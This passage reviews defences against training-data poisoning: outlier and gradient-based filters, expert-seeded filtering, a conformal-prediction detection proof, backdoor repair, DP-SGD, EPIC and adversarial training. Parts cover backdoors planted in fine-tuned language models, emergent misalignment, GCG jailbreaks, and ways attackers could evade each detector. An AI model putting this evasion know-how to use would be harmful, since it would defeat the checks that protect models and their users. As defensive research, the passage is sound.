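Most of the papers on poisoning reinforcement learning measured the damage but didn't test a detector on the altered log. Researchers have tested detection more thoroughly on images and text. A detector can score single training examples, compare a whole dataset with a trusted one, or inspect the finished model. The sequential detector for world models scores whole trajectories, which puts it between the first two. Scores for single examples are the most useful, because the defender can delete whatever the detector flags and train on the rest. If the warning is about a whole dataset or model, the defender still has to find the poisons, repair the model or start again.

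False alarms matter because poisons are rare. Suppose a share $f$ of the data is poisoned, and the detector flags a share $d$ of the poisons and a share $a$ of the clean examples. The proportion of flagged examples that really are poisons is then

$$\frac{f d}{f d + (1 - f)\,a}$$

If 1% of the data is poisoned and a detector catches 90% of the poisons but wrongly flags 5% of the clean data, only about 15% of the examples it flags are poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the defender would delete 450 poisons and 2,475 clean images. Losing that many clean images usually does little harm when the dataset is large, but it may when the dataset is small.

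### Outlier filtering

In 2020, Geiping and colleagues tested outlier filtering against gradient matching on a class of 5,000 images, 2,000 of which were poisons. Removing 500 images as outliers caught 248 poisons, while removing 500 at random would have caught about 200. The difference is too large to be luck, but it hardly helps the defender, because the filter also discarded 252 clean images and reduced the poisoned share of the class only from 40% to 39%.

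The filter might have done better against feature collision, whose poisons cluster near the target example's features, away from the rest of their class. Gradient matching controls only the sum of the poisons' gradients, so no single poison needs the target's last-layer features. The poisons therefore spread through the same region of feature space as the clean images. Training helps keep them there because the victim model learns to group them with the class they are labeled as.

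A larger share of poisons also makes any shift harder to see. Suppose poisoning moved the features of every poison by the same distance $s$ in the same direction. If poisons make up a share $q$ of the class, the class average moves by $qs$ in that direction. The poisons then lie $(1-q)s$ from the average, and the typical clean image lies $qs$ from it. These distances are $0.9s$ and $0.1s$ at $q = 10\%$, but $0.6s$ and $0.4s$ at $q = 40\%$, and ordinary variation between images could easily hide the smaller difference.

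Comparing an image with its neighbours instead of the class average has not solved the problem, as the low counts for Deep k-NN in *SAGE* showed.

### Comparing each image with every class

De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, looked for images that had moved toward another class rather than images that were far from their own. They reasoned that if a poisoned picture of a ship makes a network misclassify a frog, some of the network's layers must represent the ship and a frog similarly.

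Their detector uses a pretrained network with batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing between other layers. At each of these layers $i$, it records the mean $\mu_i$ and the variance $\sigma_i^2$ of every channel, both for the single image and for each class as a whole. The distance between image $x$ and class $c$ is

$$d(x, c) = \sum_i \gamma_i \Big[\beta\big(1 - \cos(\mu_i(x), \mu_i(c))\big) + (1 - \beta)\big(1 - \cos(\sigma_i^2(x), \sigma_i^2(c))\big)\Big]$$

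The weights $\gamma_i$ set the importance of each layer, and $\beta$ sets the balance between means and variances. The detector removes an image if its label differs from the nearest class.

In the main test, the researchers pretrained networks on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images, froze them, and trained a final classifier on 500 other images. The attacker knew the frozen network, used bounds from 10 to 30, and poisoned 14% of the 500 images, or 70. The set had only 50 ships, so the poisons probably outnumbered the clean ships. The table gives averages over four architectures, counting only gradient-matching attacks that succeeded without a defence.

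| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on other images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | not reported |
| Deep k-NN | 48% | 87.4% |
| Spectral signatures | 66% | 64.6% |
| Distance to every class | 4% | 89.6% |

Spectral signatures removes images that are outliers along the direction in which a class's features vary most. A classifier trained on clean data alone reached 89.6% accuracy, so the new detector barely lowered accuracy. De Gaspari and colleagues do not report how many clean images the new detector removed. EPIC, which drops examples during training, stopped every attack on ResNet-18, but accuracy fell to 73% or less.

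These results apply to transfer learning, in which the victim freezes a pretrained network and trains only a final classifier on its features. A poison can therefore influence the classifier only by changing those features. When the victim trains every layer, a poison can work in other ways, and the defender has no trusted network to measure it with. The researchers leave training from scratch to future work.

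They also found that the poisons the detector missed had mostly failed to affect the classifier. This suggests that a poison close enough to its own class to evade the detector would lose its effect. But they made this comparison on only one pair of classes, with attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knew the frozen network could add the distance above to the poisoning objective and look for poisons that evade the detector and still affect the classifier.

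### Starting from confirmed poisons

The defence in *SAGE* (October 2026) does work against gradient matching when the victim trains from scratch. It starts with 22 images that an expert has checked: two poisons, and two clean images from each of the ten classes. A separate network, trained on a different set of photographs, turns each image into a feature vector $z$. Every other training image then receives a score, which is a weighted average of the expert's verdicts:

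$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau \cos(z_i, z_j)}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau \cos(z_i, z_j)}}$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a confirmed clean image, and $\tau$ controls how much the nearest images dominate. The defence removes an image if its score is at least 0.5. Most of the weight goes to the checked images that look most like the one being scored, so for an image in the poisoned class, the decision largely depends on whether it is more like the two poisons or the two clean images of that class. The method fits no parameters to the 22 images, so it can't overfit to them.

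Against gradient matching, the defence found nearly all the poisons and reduced the attack success rate to 0–5%. It also removed 331–417 clean images, less than 1% of the clean data. If most of these came from the poisoned class, that class would have lost 7–9% of its clean images.

Accuracy fell from 95% to 90%, but probably not because of the filter. It fell about as much with Deep k-NN, which removed fewer than 250 images in total. A difference in how the researchers trained the defended and undefended models would explain both drops better than the loss of so little data.

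The choice of clean images matters more than their number. When the researchers picked them at random, the filter removed 1,500–2,200 clean images, compared with about 200 when they took two from each class in the same experiment. The filter also needed about five confirmed poisons to find most of the others.

Finding the first two poisoned images may be the hardest part. With 1% of the data poisoned, an expert who never makes a mistake would have to check about 200 randomly chosen images. Zeng and colleagues' annotators detected at most 14% of poisons, and at that rate the expert would have to check more than 1,400 images. *SAGE* assumes that the expert's verdicts are correct and does not test the effect of errors.

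The defence was weaker against clean-label backdoors, which still succeeded 13–46% of the time, down from about 90%. The defence also assumes that the poisons resemble one another, but an attacker using gradient matching could make them more varied. The researchers expect this to make each poison less effective, but they did not test it.

### The spread of a text example's gradient

A defender can also examine the gradients themselves. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, do this for data used to fine-tune language models. They compute each example's gradient for the model's output layer, which turns the internal representation into scores for possible next tokens. This gradient is a matrix, and its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ measure how much of it lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The filter takes the 16 largest from part of the matrix, divides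 each by their total to get shares $p_j$, and computes

$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j$$

This normalised entropy is 0 if the whole gradient lies along one direction, 0.25 if it is split equally between two, and 1 if it is split equally among all 16. Poisoned examples tended to score higher. The filter places its cut-off in the gap between low and high scores, or at 0.7 if there is no clear gap.

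Zhao and colleagues tested the filter with Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, on four question-answering datasets and four kinds of backdoor, with 10% of the data poisoned. In all 16 combinations, it found every poisoned example and the attack success rate fell to zero. The amount of clean data it removed varied. On one dataset, WebQA, the reported scores imply that 42–46% of the removed examples were clean, or 8–10% of all the clean data. On the other three, it removed less than 1% of the clean data. The model's accuracy barely changed, even on WebQA.

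Finding every poison may not have been necessary to stop the backdoors. An earlier filter based on clustering gradients missed about 11% of the poisons on WebQA and removed no clean examples, yet the backdoors failed completely. The new filter has a clearer advantage when poisons are very rare or outnumber the clean data, because clustering works badly in those cases. The new filter found every poison at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%.

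The researchers explain the higher entropy by saying that a poisoned example has to teach the model both the normal task and the backdoor. Response length may also matter. The output-layer gradient is a sum with one term per response token, and a term is large when the model gave that token a low probability. Every attack in the tests added the same sentence, an invitation to click on a malicious link, to an otherwise short answer. These extra low-probability tokens could spread the gradient over more directions even without a trigger. If so, an attacker could evade the filter with a backdoor that changes only a word or two of the response. Zhao and colleagues describe one adaptive attack, called gradient dilution, and discuss a possible stronger one. The main tests use visible triggers or a change of style, and none uses gradient matching.

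### Tracing a behaviour back to its data

In *Follow the Gradient* (October 2026), Reddy, Abbas and colleagues use the calculation behind gradient matching for defence. The defender starts with examples of harmful behaviour and looks for training data whose gradients point in the same direction.

Storing full gradients for a million examples would take far too much space, so they use only the last four blocks of the network and compress each layer's gradient into two short vectors, $u$ and $v$. The score for training example $i$ and harmful example $j$ is

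$$\sum_{\ell} (u_{\ell,i} \cdot u_{\ell,j})\,(v_{\ell,i} \cdot v_{\ell,j})$$

where $\ell$ runs over the layers. It is a compressed version of the earlier rule for when two examples push a layer in the same direction.

Reddy and colleagues first tested it on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how closely their gradients matched those of the model's harmful answers. The scores separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a filter that discarded 20% of the secure examples would catch about 32% of the insecure ones for Qwen and 76% for Mistral. Both AUCs come from models that had already become misaligned, so they are evidence that the method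 can help investigate a misaligned model, but not that it can prevent misalignment.

The researchers then filtered Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. They computed the gradients with a small clean model, used 43,469 unsafe responses as the harmful examples, and removed the highest-scoring fifth of the data. Computing the gradients for the whole dataset took about an hour on eight high-end GPUs. They trained three small language models on the remaining data and attacked each with GCG, which adds an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request.

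| Model | GCG success, all data | Worst 20% removed by a language-model judge | Top 20% removed by gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The judge, which rated each example's safety from its text, removed as many examples as the gradient filter but made little difference, so the examples responsible evidently did not look dangerous. Although the gradient filter discarded about 188,000 examples, most of them apparently harmless, the models trained on the rest scored about as well on general, coding, mathematics and medical tests as models trained on all the data.

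Nobody had deliberately poisoned Tulu 3. Reddy and colleagues compare its harmful effects to clean-label poisoning because the data looks harmless, and they suggest pairing their method with poison detectors. For a targeted attack, though, the defender would need to know the target example to compute the right gradient. The method therefore suits defenders who already know what behaviour they are worried about, such as unsafe answers, or who are investigating an attack that has already been discovered. An attacker who knew the scoring model could also spread the effect over many examples, each scoring just below the cut-off.

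### A proof that effective poisoning is detectable

These detectors all rely on patterns observed in particular attacks. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid relying on such patterns. They argue that any successful attack leaves a difference that a statistical test can find, however much computation the attacker has.

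Conformal prediction relies on the assumption that clean data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the examples doesn't change how probable the dataset is. A score measures how strange it would be for input $x$ to have label $y$, given a model trained on dataset $D$. The p-value $p_D(x, y)$ is the share of reference examples, counting the new one, that are at least as strange as the new one. The prediction set contains every label whose p-value exceeds a threshold $t$. If the new example is exchangeable with the others, the set contains the true label with probability at least $1 - t$.

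The test compares the prediction sets from two datasets, one known to be clean and one under suspicion. If both are clean, each set should usually contain the true label, so they should overlap. Esfandiari and colleagues calculate that the sets will fail to overlap with probability at most

$$1 - (1 - t)^2$$

which is 9.75% for $t = 5\%$. In an effective attack, the two sets have no label in common. Suppose the p-values for a picture of an otter are as follows.

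| Label | Clean dataset | Suspect dataset | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otter | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Labrador | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.02 |

At $t = 5\%$, the clean dataset allows only "otter" and the suspect dataset allows only "Labrador". The highest number in the last column is 0.03, which is below the threshold, so the test raises an alarm.

#### What the proof leaves open

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because its definition of an effective attack almost includes detectability. An attack counts as effective only if the clean dataset rules out the attacker's label and the poisoned dataset rules out every other label, so the sets cannot overlap. The theorem doesn't cover an attack that makes "Labrador" the most likely label but leaves "otter" plausible, even though that attack would still fool the classifier. An attacker could adapt by aiming for this weaker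 result, but the attack would be less reliable.

The calculation also assumes that the two datasets, each combined with the same new example, are independent, which they generally can't be because they share that example. Even without independence, $2t$ is a valid limit, because the chance that at least one of two sets misses the true label is never more than the sum of the separate chances. At $t = 5\%$ this gives 10% instead of 9.75%.

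The need for clean data is a bigger practical problem. The test compares a suspect dataset with a clean one large enough to train a reference model, and Esfandiari and colleagues do not know how small the clean dataset can be. A developer can use the test to check whether someone has tampered with a source that used to be clean, but not to check a dataset newly scraped from the web, because there is no clean version to compare it with.

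#### The test on gradient matching

The researchers ran the test on held-out inputs, not training examples. For gradient matching, they trained 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models on CIFAR-10, with 1.1% of the data poisoned. The attack succeeded 35% of the time, far less often than in most other experiments with a similar fraction of poisoned data. At a threshold of 0.15, the test missed 9% of the attacks, which would be consistent with three misses among 35 successful attacks. It raised false alarms on 3% of clean inputs, well below the theoretical limit of about 28%.

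The result shows that the test can reveal the attack if the defender happens to run it on the target example. The test wouldn't identify which training images to remove, because both models would normally label the poisoned Labradors correctly. A defender who ran it on 10,000 ordinary inputs and the target would get about 300 false alarms and at most one true alarm.

The test did better on visible patches. At the two highest poisoning rates on CIFAR-10, it missed 1.2–1.4% of patched images and falsely flagged 1.0–1.6% of clean ones. Part of this may be because patched images look odd. Even when the suspect dataset was identical to the clean one, the test flagged 9.8% of the patched images.

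### Over-poisoning and under-poisoning

If the poisons get through every filter, the defender can still examine or repair the finished model. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, argued that researchers had underestimated such defences by testing detection and repair separately. An attacker who uses many poisons makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect, which they call over-poisoning. Using few poisons has the opposite effect, which they call under-poisoning, and a successful attacker has to avoid both.

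#### Two games

They define the two properties as games between attacker and defender. In the robustness game, the defender collects $n$ clean images and $m$ poisons, may filter them, and trains a model. The defender then repairs it using $r$ trusted images and deploys it. The outcome is the model's accuracy on clean images and the attack success rate that remains. The defender wants a large gap between the two:

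$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{accuracy} - \text{attack success rate}\big]$$

In the detectability game, a referee trains one model on poisoned data and one on the same amount of clean data, then tosses a coin to decide which to give the defender. Using the model and $r$ trusted images, but not the training data, the defender must say whether the model is poisoned, which a random guess would get right half the time.

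#### The detector and the repair

The usual way to detect a backdoor is to search for a small pattern that makes the model assign any image to one class. Neural Cleanse does this, but it often finds a pattern other than the backdoor trigger, because clean networks also have patterns with this effect. On CIFAR-10 it produced a pattern that looked like an airplane, so the model classified images containing it as airplanes.

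Lukas and Kerschbaum repair a copy of the model, then search for a pattern that fools the original but not the repaired copy. The repair should remove a planted trigger but leave the model's natural weaknesses in place.

The repair trains the copy on trusted images to minimise

$$\text{classification loss} + \lambda_S S + \lambda_P \lVert \theta - \tilde{\theta} \rVert$$

where $\tilde{\theta}$ are the suspect model's parameters. The last term keeps the parameters close to the original ones. The term $S$ measures how similar the internal representations of the classes are to the old ones, so lowering it rearranges them. The classification loss preserves whatever the trusted images need, but nothing preserves the backdoor.

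#### The measured trade-off

The next table shows how the detector performed against a small visible patch as the number of poisons increased.

| Data and labels | Poisons | Attack success | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, false labels | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, false labels | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, correct labels | 750 | 60% | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, false labels | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
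| ImageNet, false labels | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

More poisons made the attack stronger and easier to detect, but on CIFAR-10 detection stopped improving much once the attack success rate was close to 100%. With correct labels, the attacker needed 150 times as many poisons for a slightly weaker attack, and the poisoned model was much easier to detect. An AUC of 0.80 means that a random clean model looks more suspicious than a random poisoned one 20% of the time. The ImageNet figures are less precise because each comparison used only three poisoned models.

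Removing a backdoor also lowered accuracy more when it had been planted with more poisons. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by about one percentage point with 10 poisons and by nearly two with 2,000. Lukas and Kerschbaum stopped each repair before accuracy fell by more than two points and counted a model as repaired if the attack then succeeded at most 5% of the time.

By this standard, trusted data equal to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 500 images, was enough to repair all six backdoors in the main comparison. On ImageNet, 1% was enough for only two of the six, and repairing all of them took 2.5%, or about 31,000 images. Each result comes from a single run. Ordinary fine-tuning with weight decay, which discourages large parameters, came close in several cases.

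#### Attackers who adapt

Lukas and Kerschbaum also designed two attacks against their own defences. The first splits the trigger into eight pieces, puts one piece in each poison, and shows the model several together after deployment. It still succeeded at least 35% of the time after repair with 5% trusted data, but was easy to detect. In the second, the attacker controls the training and hides the backdoor in a small part of the model's parameters. This attack succeeded at least 75% of the time after repair, with a detection AUC of at most 0.66. It is model poisoning rather than data poisoning, so it doesn't contradict the researchers' finding that no data poisoning attack they tested was both robust and undetectable.

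Backdoors were harder to remove from CLIP, a larger model that links images and text. Using 1% of trusted data could not remove most of them within the two-point limit, and removing them fully meant losing up to eight points. But the detector reliably recognised the poisoned models. Later work has found poisoned models that are harder to tell from clean ones. In 2026, Riaño and colleagues found that three of their four poisoned world models had error rates within the normal range, although they did not search for a trigger.

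#### What carries over to gradient matching

Lukas and Kerschbaum tested their detector on backdoors and left attacks without a trigger to later research. The detector would probably miss a model that misclassifies only one photo of an otter, because no pattern makes that model misclassify other images. Fine-tuning on trusted images might correct the error, but the defender could not confirm this without knowing which photo to check.

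The detector is better suited to Sleeper Agent, the backdoor version of gradient matching. That attack also succeeds more often with more poisons, so its attacker must also choose how many to use. The most similar clean-label attack in the 2023 tests uses optimised changes to the images and was among the hardest to detect. With 500 poisons on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 98% of the time, with a detection AUC of 0.68. Repairing the model with 500 trusted images reduced the attack's success rate to 1%, so for this kind of backdoor, repairing every model may be safer than repairing only those the detector flags.

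## Training methods that weaken poisoning

A developer who can't find the poisons can still change how the model trains on them. Filtering before training requires separating poisons from clean data, and repairing a finished model requires trusted examples. The methods in this section work during training and can succeed even when most of the poisons stay in the dataset, but they sacrifice some accuracy, take more computing time or discard some training data.

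### Limiting the influence of each example

Researchers developed differentially private training to stop models from revealing their training examples. It limits how much any one example can change the model, which should also limit what a poison can do. The standard algorithm, DP-SGD, shortens any example's gradient that is longer than a clipping norm $C$, then adds random noise to the sum. For a batch of $B$ examples, the training step becomes

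$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\Big(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\Big) + \text{noise}\right)$$

Each component of the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma C$, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.

Suppose a clean example has the gradient (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5, and a poison has the gradient (6, −8), with length 10. Clipping at $C = 1$ leaves the clean gradient unchanged and shrinks the poison's gradient to (0.6, −0.8). In a batch of 99 clean examples and one poison, the gradients add up to (35.7, 31.6) without clipping and (30.3, 38.8) with it. The clean examples alone would give (29.7, 39.6), so clipping removes nine tenths of the poison's effect. With $\sigma = 1$, the noise changes each component by about 1, which is enough to hide what remains of the poison but small compared with the clean sum.

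Twenty such poisons in one batch would still contribute a total of (12, −16) after clipping, which is far too large for the noise to mask. Gradient matching relies on the combined effect of many poisons, and their individual gradients may be too small for clipping to change.

The noise also makes training harder, because it affects every parameter. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters, noise with $\sigma = C = 1$ has a typical length of about 3,300, while the sum of 128 clipped gradients has a length of at most 128. The noise points in a new random direction at each step, so much of it cancels over time, but the trained network is still less accurate.

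#### The 2020 tests

*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* tested DP-SGD in 2020 against attacks older than gradient matching. The paper uses "gradient shaping" to mean any defence that limits the length of poisons' gradients and brings their direction closer to that of clean gradients. Its targeted attacks used feature collision against a victim who was retraining an existing model. The last column gives the share of the clean model's accuracy lost when the defence is used.

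| Poisons | Data and model | Defence | Success without defence | Success with defence | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Shopping records, logistic regression | Clipping | 47% | 9% | under 10% |
| One | CIFAR-10, convolutional network | Clipping | 50% | 21% | 48% |
| One | CIFAR-10, convolutional network | Clipping and noise | 50% | 21% | 15% |
| Several | Shopping records, logistic regression | Clipping | 100% | about 95% or more | about 1% |
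| Several | Shopping records, logistic regression | Clipping and noise | 100% | 7% | 75% |

Clipping worked fairly well against a single poison. When attackers could use several poisons, clipping raised the average number they needed from about one to more than five but hardly reduced their success rate. Only heavy noise stopped those attacks, and it ruined the model. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model misclassified the target after any epoch of retraining, so the reported success rates may be higher than they would be for the finished models.

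Clipping had mixed results against attacks on overall accuracy. When the poisons equaled 40% of the clean data, random label flips lowered the model's accuracy by 2.8% without clipping and 1.1% with it. Against a stronger attack, strict clipping increased the loss from about 18% to 22%. That attack used thousands of copies of three images, so a search for duplicates would have found it.

"Witches' Brew", the 2020 paper that introduced gradient matching, also tested this kind of defence, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and ε = 16. With the clipping norm fixed, adding enough noise to bring the attack success rate below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. An attacker who knew the noise level could weaken the defence by adding similar noise while crafting the poisons.

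The test clipped the gradient of each whole batch, not each example's gradient, so it gave no privacy guarantee for single examples. Shortening a batch's gradient doesn't change the poison's share of it. In the numerical example, the average gradient of the unclipped batch is only 0.48 long, so clipping it to a norm of 1 would not change it. The protection probably came from the noise, and per-example clipping might have given a different result.

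Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, found that differentially private training caused a smaller but still large loss of accuracy at ε = 8. After 200 epochs, it reduced accuracy from 95% to 81% and the success of gradient matching from 45% to 2%.

#### A guarantee for a limited number of changes

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise, to prove that certain attacks must fail. Because DP-SGD is random, the developer can train many models on the same data and count how often they predict each label for a given input. If one label leads by a wide enough margin, differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing up to $R$ training examples could not change the most common prediction. This holds for any attack within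 that limit, including gradient matching. Altering an image counts as one removal and one addition, so a guarantee against 500 poisoned images needs $R = 1{,}000$.

The developer has to train many models and accept lower accuracy. The guarantee also weakens with every epoch, and the experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 used only eight to ten epochs, compared with 40 to 200 in most tests of gradient matching.

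The paper also analyses a simpler method, which splits the data into parts, trains one model on each, and takes a vote. With 100 parts, even a unanimous result holds only if at most 49 votes change, so the method can't guarantee anything against 500 poisons spread over all the parts.

### Dropping isolated examples

Yang and colleagues based EPIC, the defence they proposed in 2022, on the observation that most poisons contribute little. They trained on different subsets of 500 gradient-matching poisons to find the smallest subset that made the attack succeed. About 8% of the poisons, or 40 images, were enough, and the attack failed without them.

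Their explanation is that the perturbation bound prevents most images from matching the adversarial gradient closely. Where the loss is smooth around an image, small pixel changes barely affect its gradient. These ineffective poisons have similar gradients, which form clusters. A few images lie near sharp changes in the loss, where a small pixel change can greatly affect the gradient. During training, the gradients of these effective poisons move away from their own class toward the adversarial gradient. Each starts from a different image and takes a different path, so after a few epochs their gradients resemble neither those of their class nor one another. They separate in this way before the network starts to misclassify the target.

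EPIC drops such isolated examples as training goes on:

1. Train normally for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs.
2. In each class, choose a set of medoids, which are examples whose gradients together represent the class well. Medoids make up 10–30% of the data.
3. Assign every other example to the medoid with the most similar gradient.
4. Drop each medoid that has no other example assigned to it.
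5. Train on the remaining data, and repeat steps 2 to 4 every few epochs.

Suppose a class has four examples with gradients (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1), (0.95, −0.1) and (0, 1), and EPIC chooses two medoids. One medoid will be one of the first three examples, and the other two will join its cluster. The second medoid will be (0, 1). No other example joins its cluster, so EPIC drops it. To save computation, EPIC compares only the last layer's gradients.

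Ranking examples by loss or by the network's confidence worked less well, because the effective poisons were often not extreme by either measure.

#### Results in 2022 and 2026

Yang and colleagues tested EPIC on 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data poisoned, ε = 8 and 200 epochs of training.

| Share of data chosen as medoids | Attack success | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
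| No defence | 45% | 95.0% | 1 h 18 min |
| 10% | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1 h 50 min |
| 20% | 1.0% | 89.7% | 1 h 35 min |
| 30% | 0.7% | 87.1% | 1 h 28 min |

With more medoids, EPIC drops more examples, which lowers accuracy but shortens training. EPIC was less effective against the Sleeper Agent backdoor, where the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 12% and the model's accuracy fell from 94% to 88%.

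A different group confirmed the main result in October 2026. In the tests for *SAGE*, EPIC reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 75–100% to 5–10%. Accuracy with EPIC was about 88%, compared with roughly 90% for most other defences in the same test.

EPIC achieved this even though it removed fewer poisons than random deletion would have. It may have dropped the few effective poisons and kept the ineffective ones because the ineffective ones formed clusters. Confirming this would require checking which poisons were effective and comparing EPIC with random deletion. Discarding about 40% of the dataset is also risky, and on a world model the TRIM filter made an attack more harmful.

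The results on Tiny ImageNet conflict. Two groups tested Bullseye Polytope, an attack that surrounds the target example with poisons in feature space. In 2022, EPIC reduced the attack's success rate from 40% to 0% in ten trials. In 2026, EPIC left the success rate at 30% in 20 trials and lowered accuracy from 62% to 56%. These samples are small, but EPIC's effectiveness on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to datasets with many more classes and fewer images in each.

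#### Poisons that resemble one another

An attacker who knew about EPIC could try to give the effective poisons similar gradients, so that they would form a cluster and stay in the dataset. Yang and colleagues argue that this would take too much computation, since the gradients would have to stay similar throughout training, and that it might weaken the attack. They also considered an attacker who chooses the original images more carefully. They tested neither strategy, so EPIC's resistance to an attacker who adapts to it is unknown.

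The filter in *SAGE* has the opposite weakness, because it finds poisons by their resemblance to confirmed ones. Using both defences might leave the attacker less room to adapt. But EPIC compares gradients during training, while *SAGE* compares image features from a separate network, so some poisons might be clustered in their gradients but isolated in their features, and so evade both.

### Training against simulated poisons

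Ordinary adversarial training prepares a model for inputs that an attacker alters after deployment. The developer alters training images to cause errors, then trains the model to label them correctly. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) adapted the idea to poisoning in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*.

The method randomly divides each batch into simulated poisons and simulated targets. If 75% of the images are poisons, a batch of 128 has about 96 poisons and 32 targets. The false label for the targets is the most common label among the poisons, such as "cat". The method runs five steps of gradient matching, altering the poisons so that training on them would push the network to classify the targets as "cat". It then trains the network on both groups with their original labels. Over many batches, the network learns to classify the targets correctly despite the altered images.

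The defender doesn't know the real target example, so it uses random images instead. But it can compute poisons at the network's current parameters, while the attacker must use a surrogate. The method needs no clean data, though the defender must choose the perturbation bound to defend against.

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and ε = 16, the defence reduced gradient matching's success rate from 90% to 0% in 20 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be as high as 14%. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3%, and training took 4 hours 14 minutes instead of 16 minutes.

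In these tests, the attacker knew the defence and trained the surrogate with it. When the attacker also simulated the defence while crafting the poisons, the attack became weaker because the extra changes made the poisons harder to optimise.

In further tests, the defence still reduced the attack's success when the attacker poisoned up to 10% of the dataset, which is every image in one class. At 10%, a filter that compares images within the class would have no clean ones to use.

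#### Where it works less well

The defence has less effect when the victim retrains only the last layer. Without a defence, Bullseye Polytope succeeded every time. Its success rate fell to 90% when the defence simulated poisons in a quarter of each batch, to 70% with half of each batch, and to 10% with three quarters. Two filters stopped the attack completely because its poisons cluster around the target, and they reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

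Against visible backdoor patches, optimising simulated patches during training took six hours and barely helped. CutMix, a form of data augmentation, worked better and added no training time. It pastes part of one training image into another and adjusts the label to match the mixture. CutMix lowered the success rates of two different patches from 70% and 80% to about 26%, though a backdoor that works that often could still be dangerous. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point.

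### Removing the fine detail

Other methods obscure the attacker's changes without identifying which images contain them. FRIENDS adds to every training example the strongest noise that does not change the model's prediction. *HINT* (2023) describes this method and uses it for comparison.

Before training, *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) rebuilds each image with a network that can use only entries from a fixed codebook, so small alterations tend to disappear. It reports attack success of at most 1.64% with an accuracy of 91–95%, and runs about 50 times as fast as cleaning with diffusion models, which rebuild images in many steps. An adaptive attacker could include the rebuilding step while crafting poisons, as attackers already do with data augmentation.

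*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, concludes that most training-time defences are largely ineffective against clean-label and other stealthy backdoors. It includes filters among these defences and cites work from 2021 and 2022. EPIC's results show that this conclusion is too pessimistic for targeted gradient matching on CIFAR-10. The 2026 tests in *SAGE* better support the survey's conclusion about clean-label backdoors. Three established defences left success rates of at least 56% against three versions of one such attack. A fourth reduced them to 10% or less, but the model's accuracy was only 46–55%.

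### Comparing the costs

Yang and colleagues tested the three main training methods on the same poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. The table shows their 2022 results after 40 epochs, with 1% of the data poisoned. The accuracy and time columns are for the tests at ε = 8.

| Defence | Attack success, ε = 8 | Attack success, ε = 16 | Accuracy lost (points) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 90% | 0 | 15 min |
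| Differentially private training | 2% | not reported | 22.1 | 16 min |
| Simulated poisons, half of each batch | 1% | 10% | 1.8 | 2 h 2 min |
| Simulated poisons, three quarters | 0% | 0% | 4.5 | 2 h 26 min |
| EPIC, 10% medoids | 2.7% | 10% | 1.6 | 22 min |
| EPIC, 20% medoids | 1.3% | 0% | 3.5 | 19 min |

EPIC and adversarial training gave similar protection and reduced accuracy by similar amounts, but adversarial training took several times as long. On Tiny ImageNet, it took seven hours and EPIC took one. Differentially private training took almost no extra time in this test but reduced accuracy far more. Its certified version also requires training many models.

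The main advantage of these three methods over the filter in *SAGE* is that they need no clean data, whereas the filter starts from two confirmed poisons and 20 clean images. The filter's feature extractor takes about 30 minutes to train, and checking CIFAR-10 then takes four minutes. In the 2026 tests, the filter stopped gradient matching at least as well as EPIC and kept about two points more accuracy. A developer who has already found two poisons would probably do better with the filter. If the developer has found none, EPIC needs the least compute of those methods with recent support, at least on a dataset like CIFAR-10. The *SAGE* comparison did not include adversarial training, so the strong results for adversarial training still rest on the tests from 2021 and 2022.
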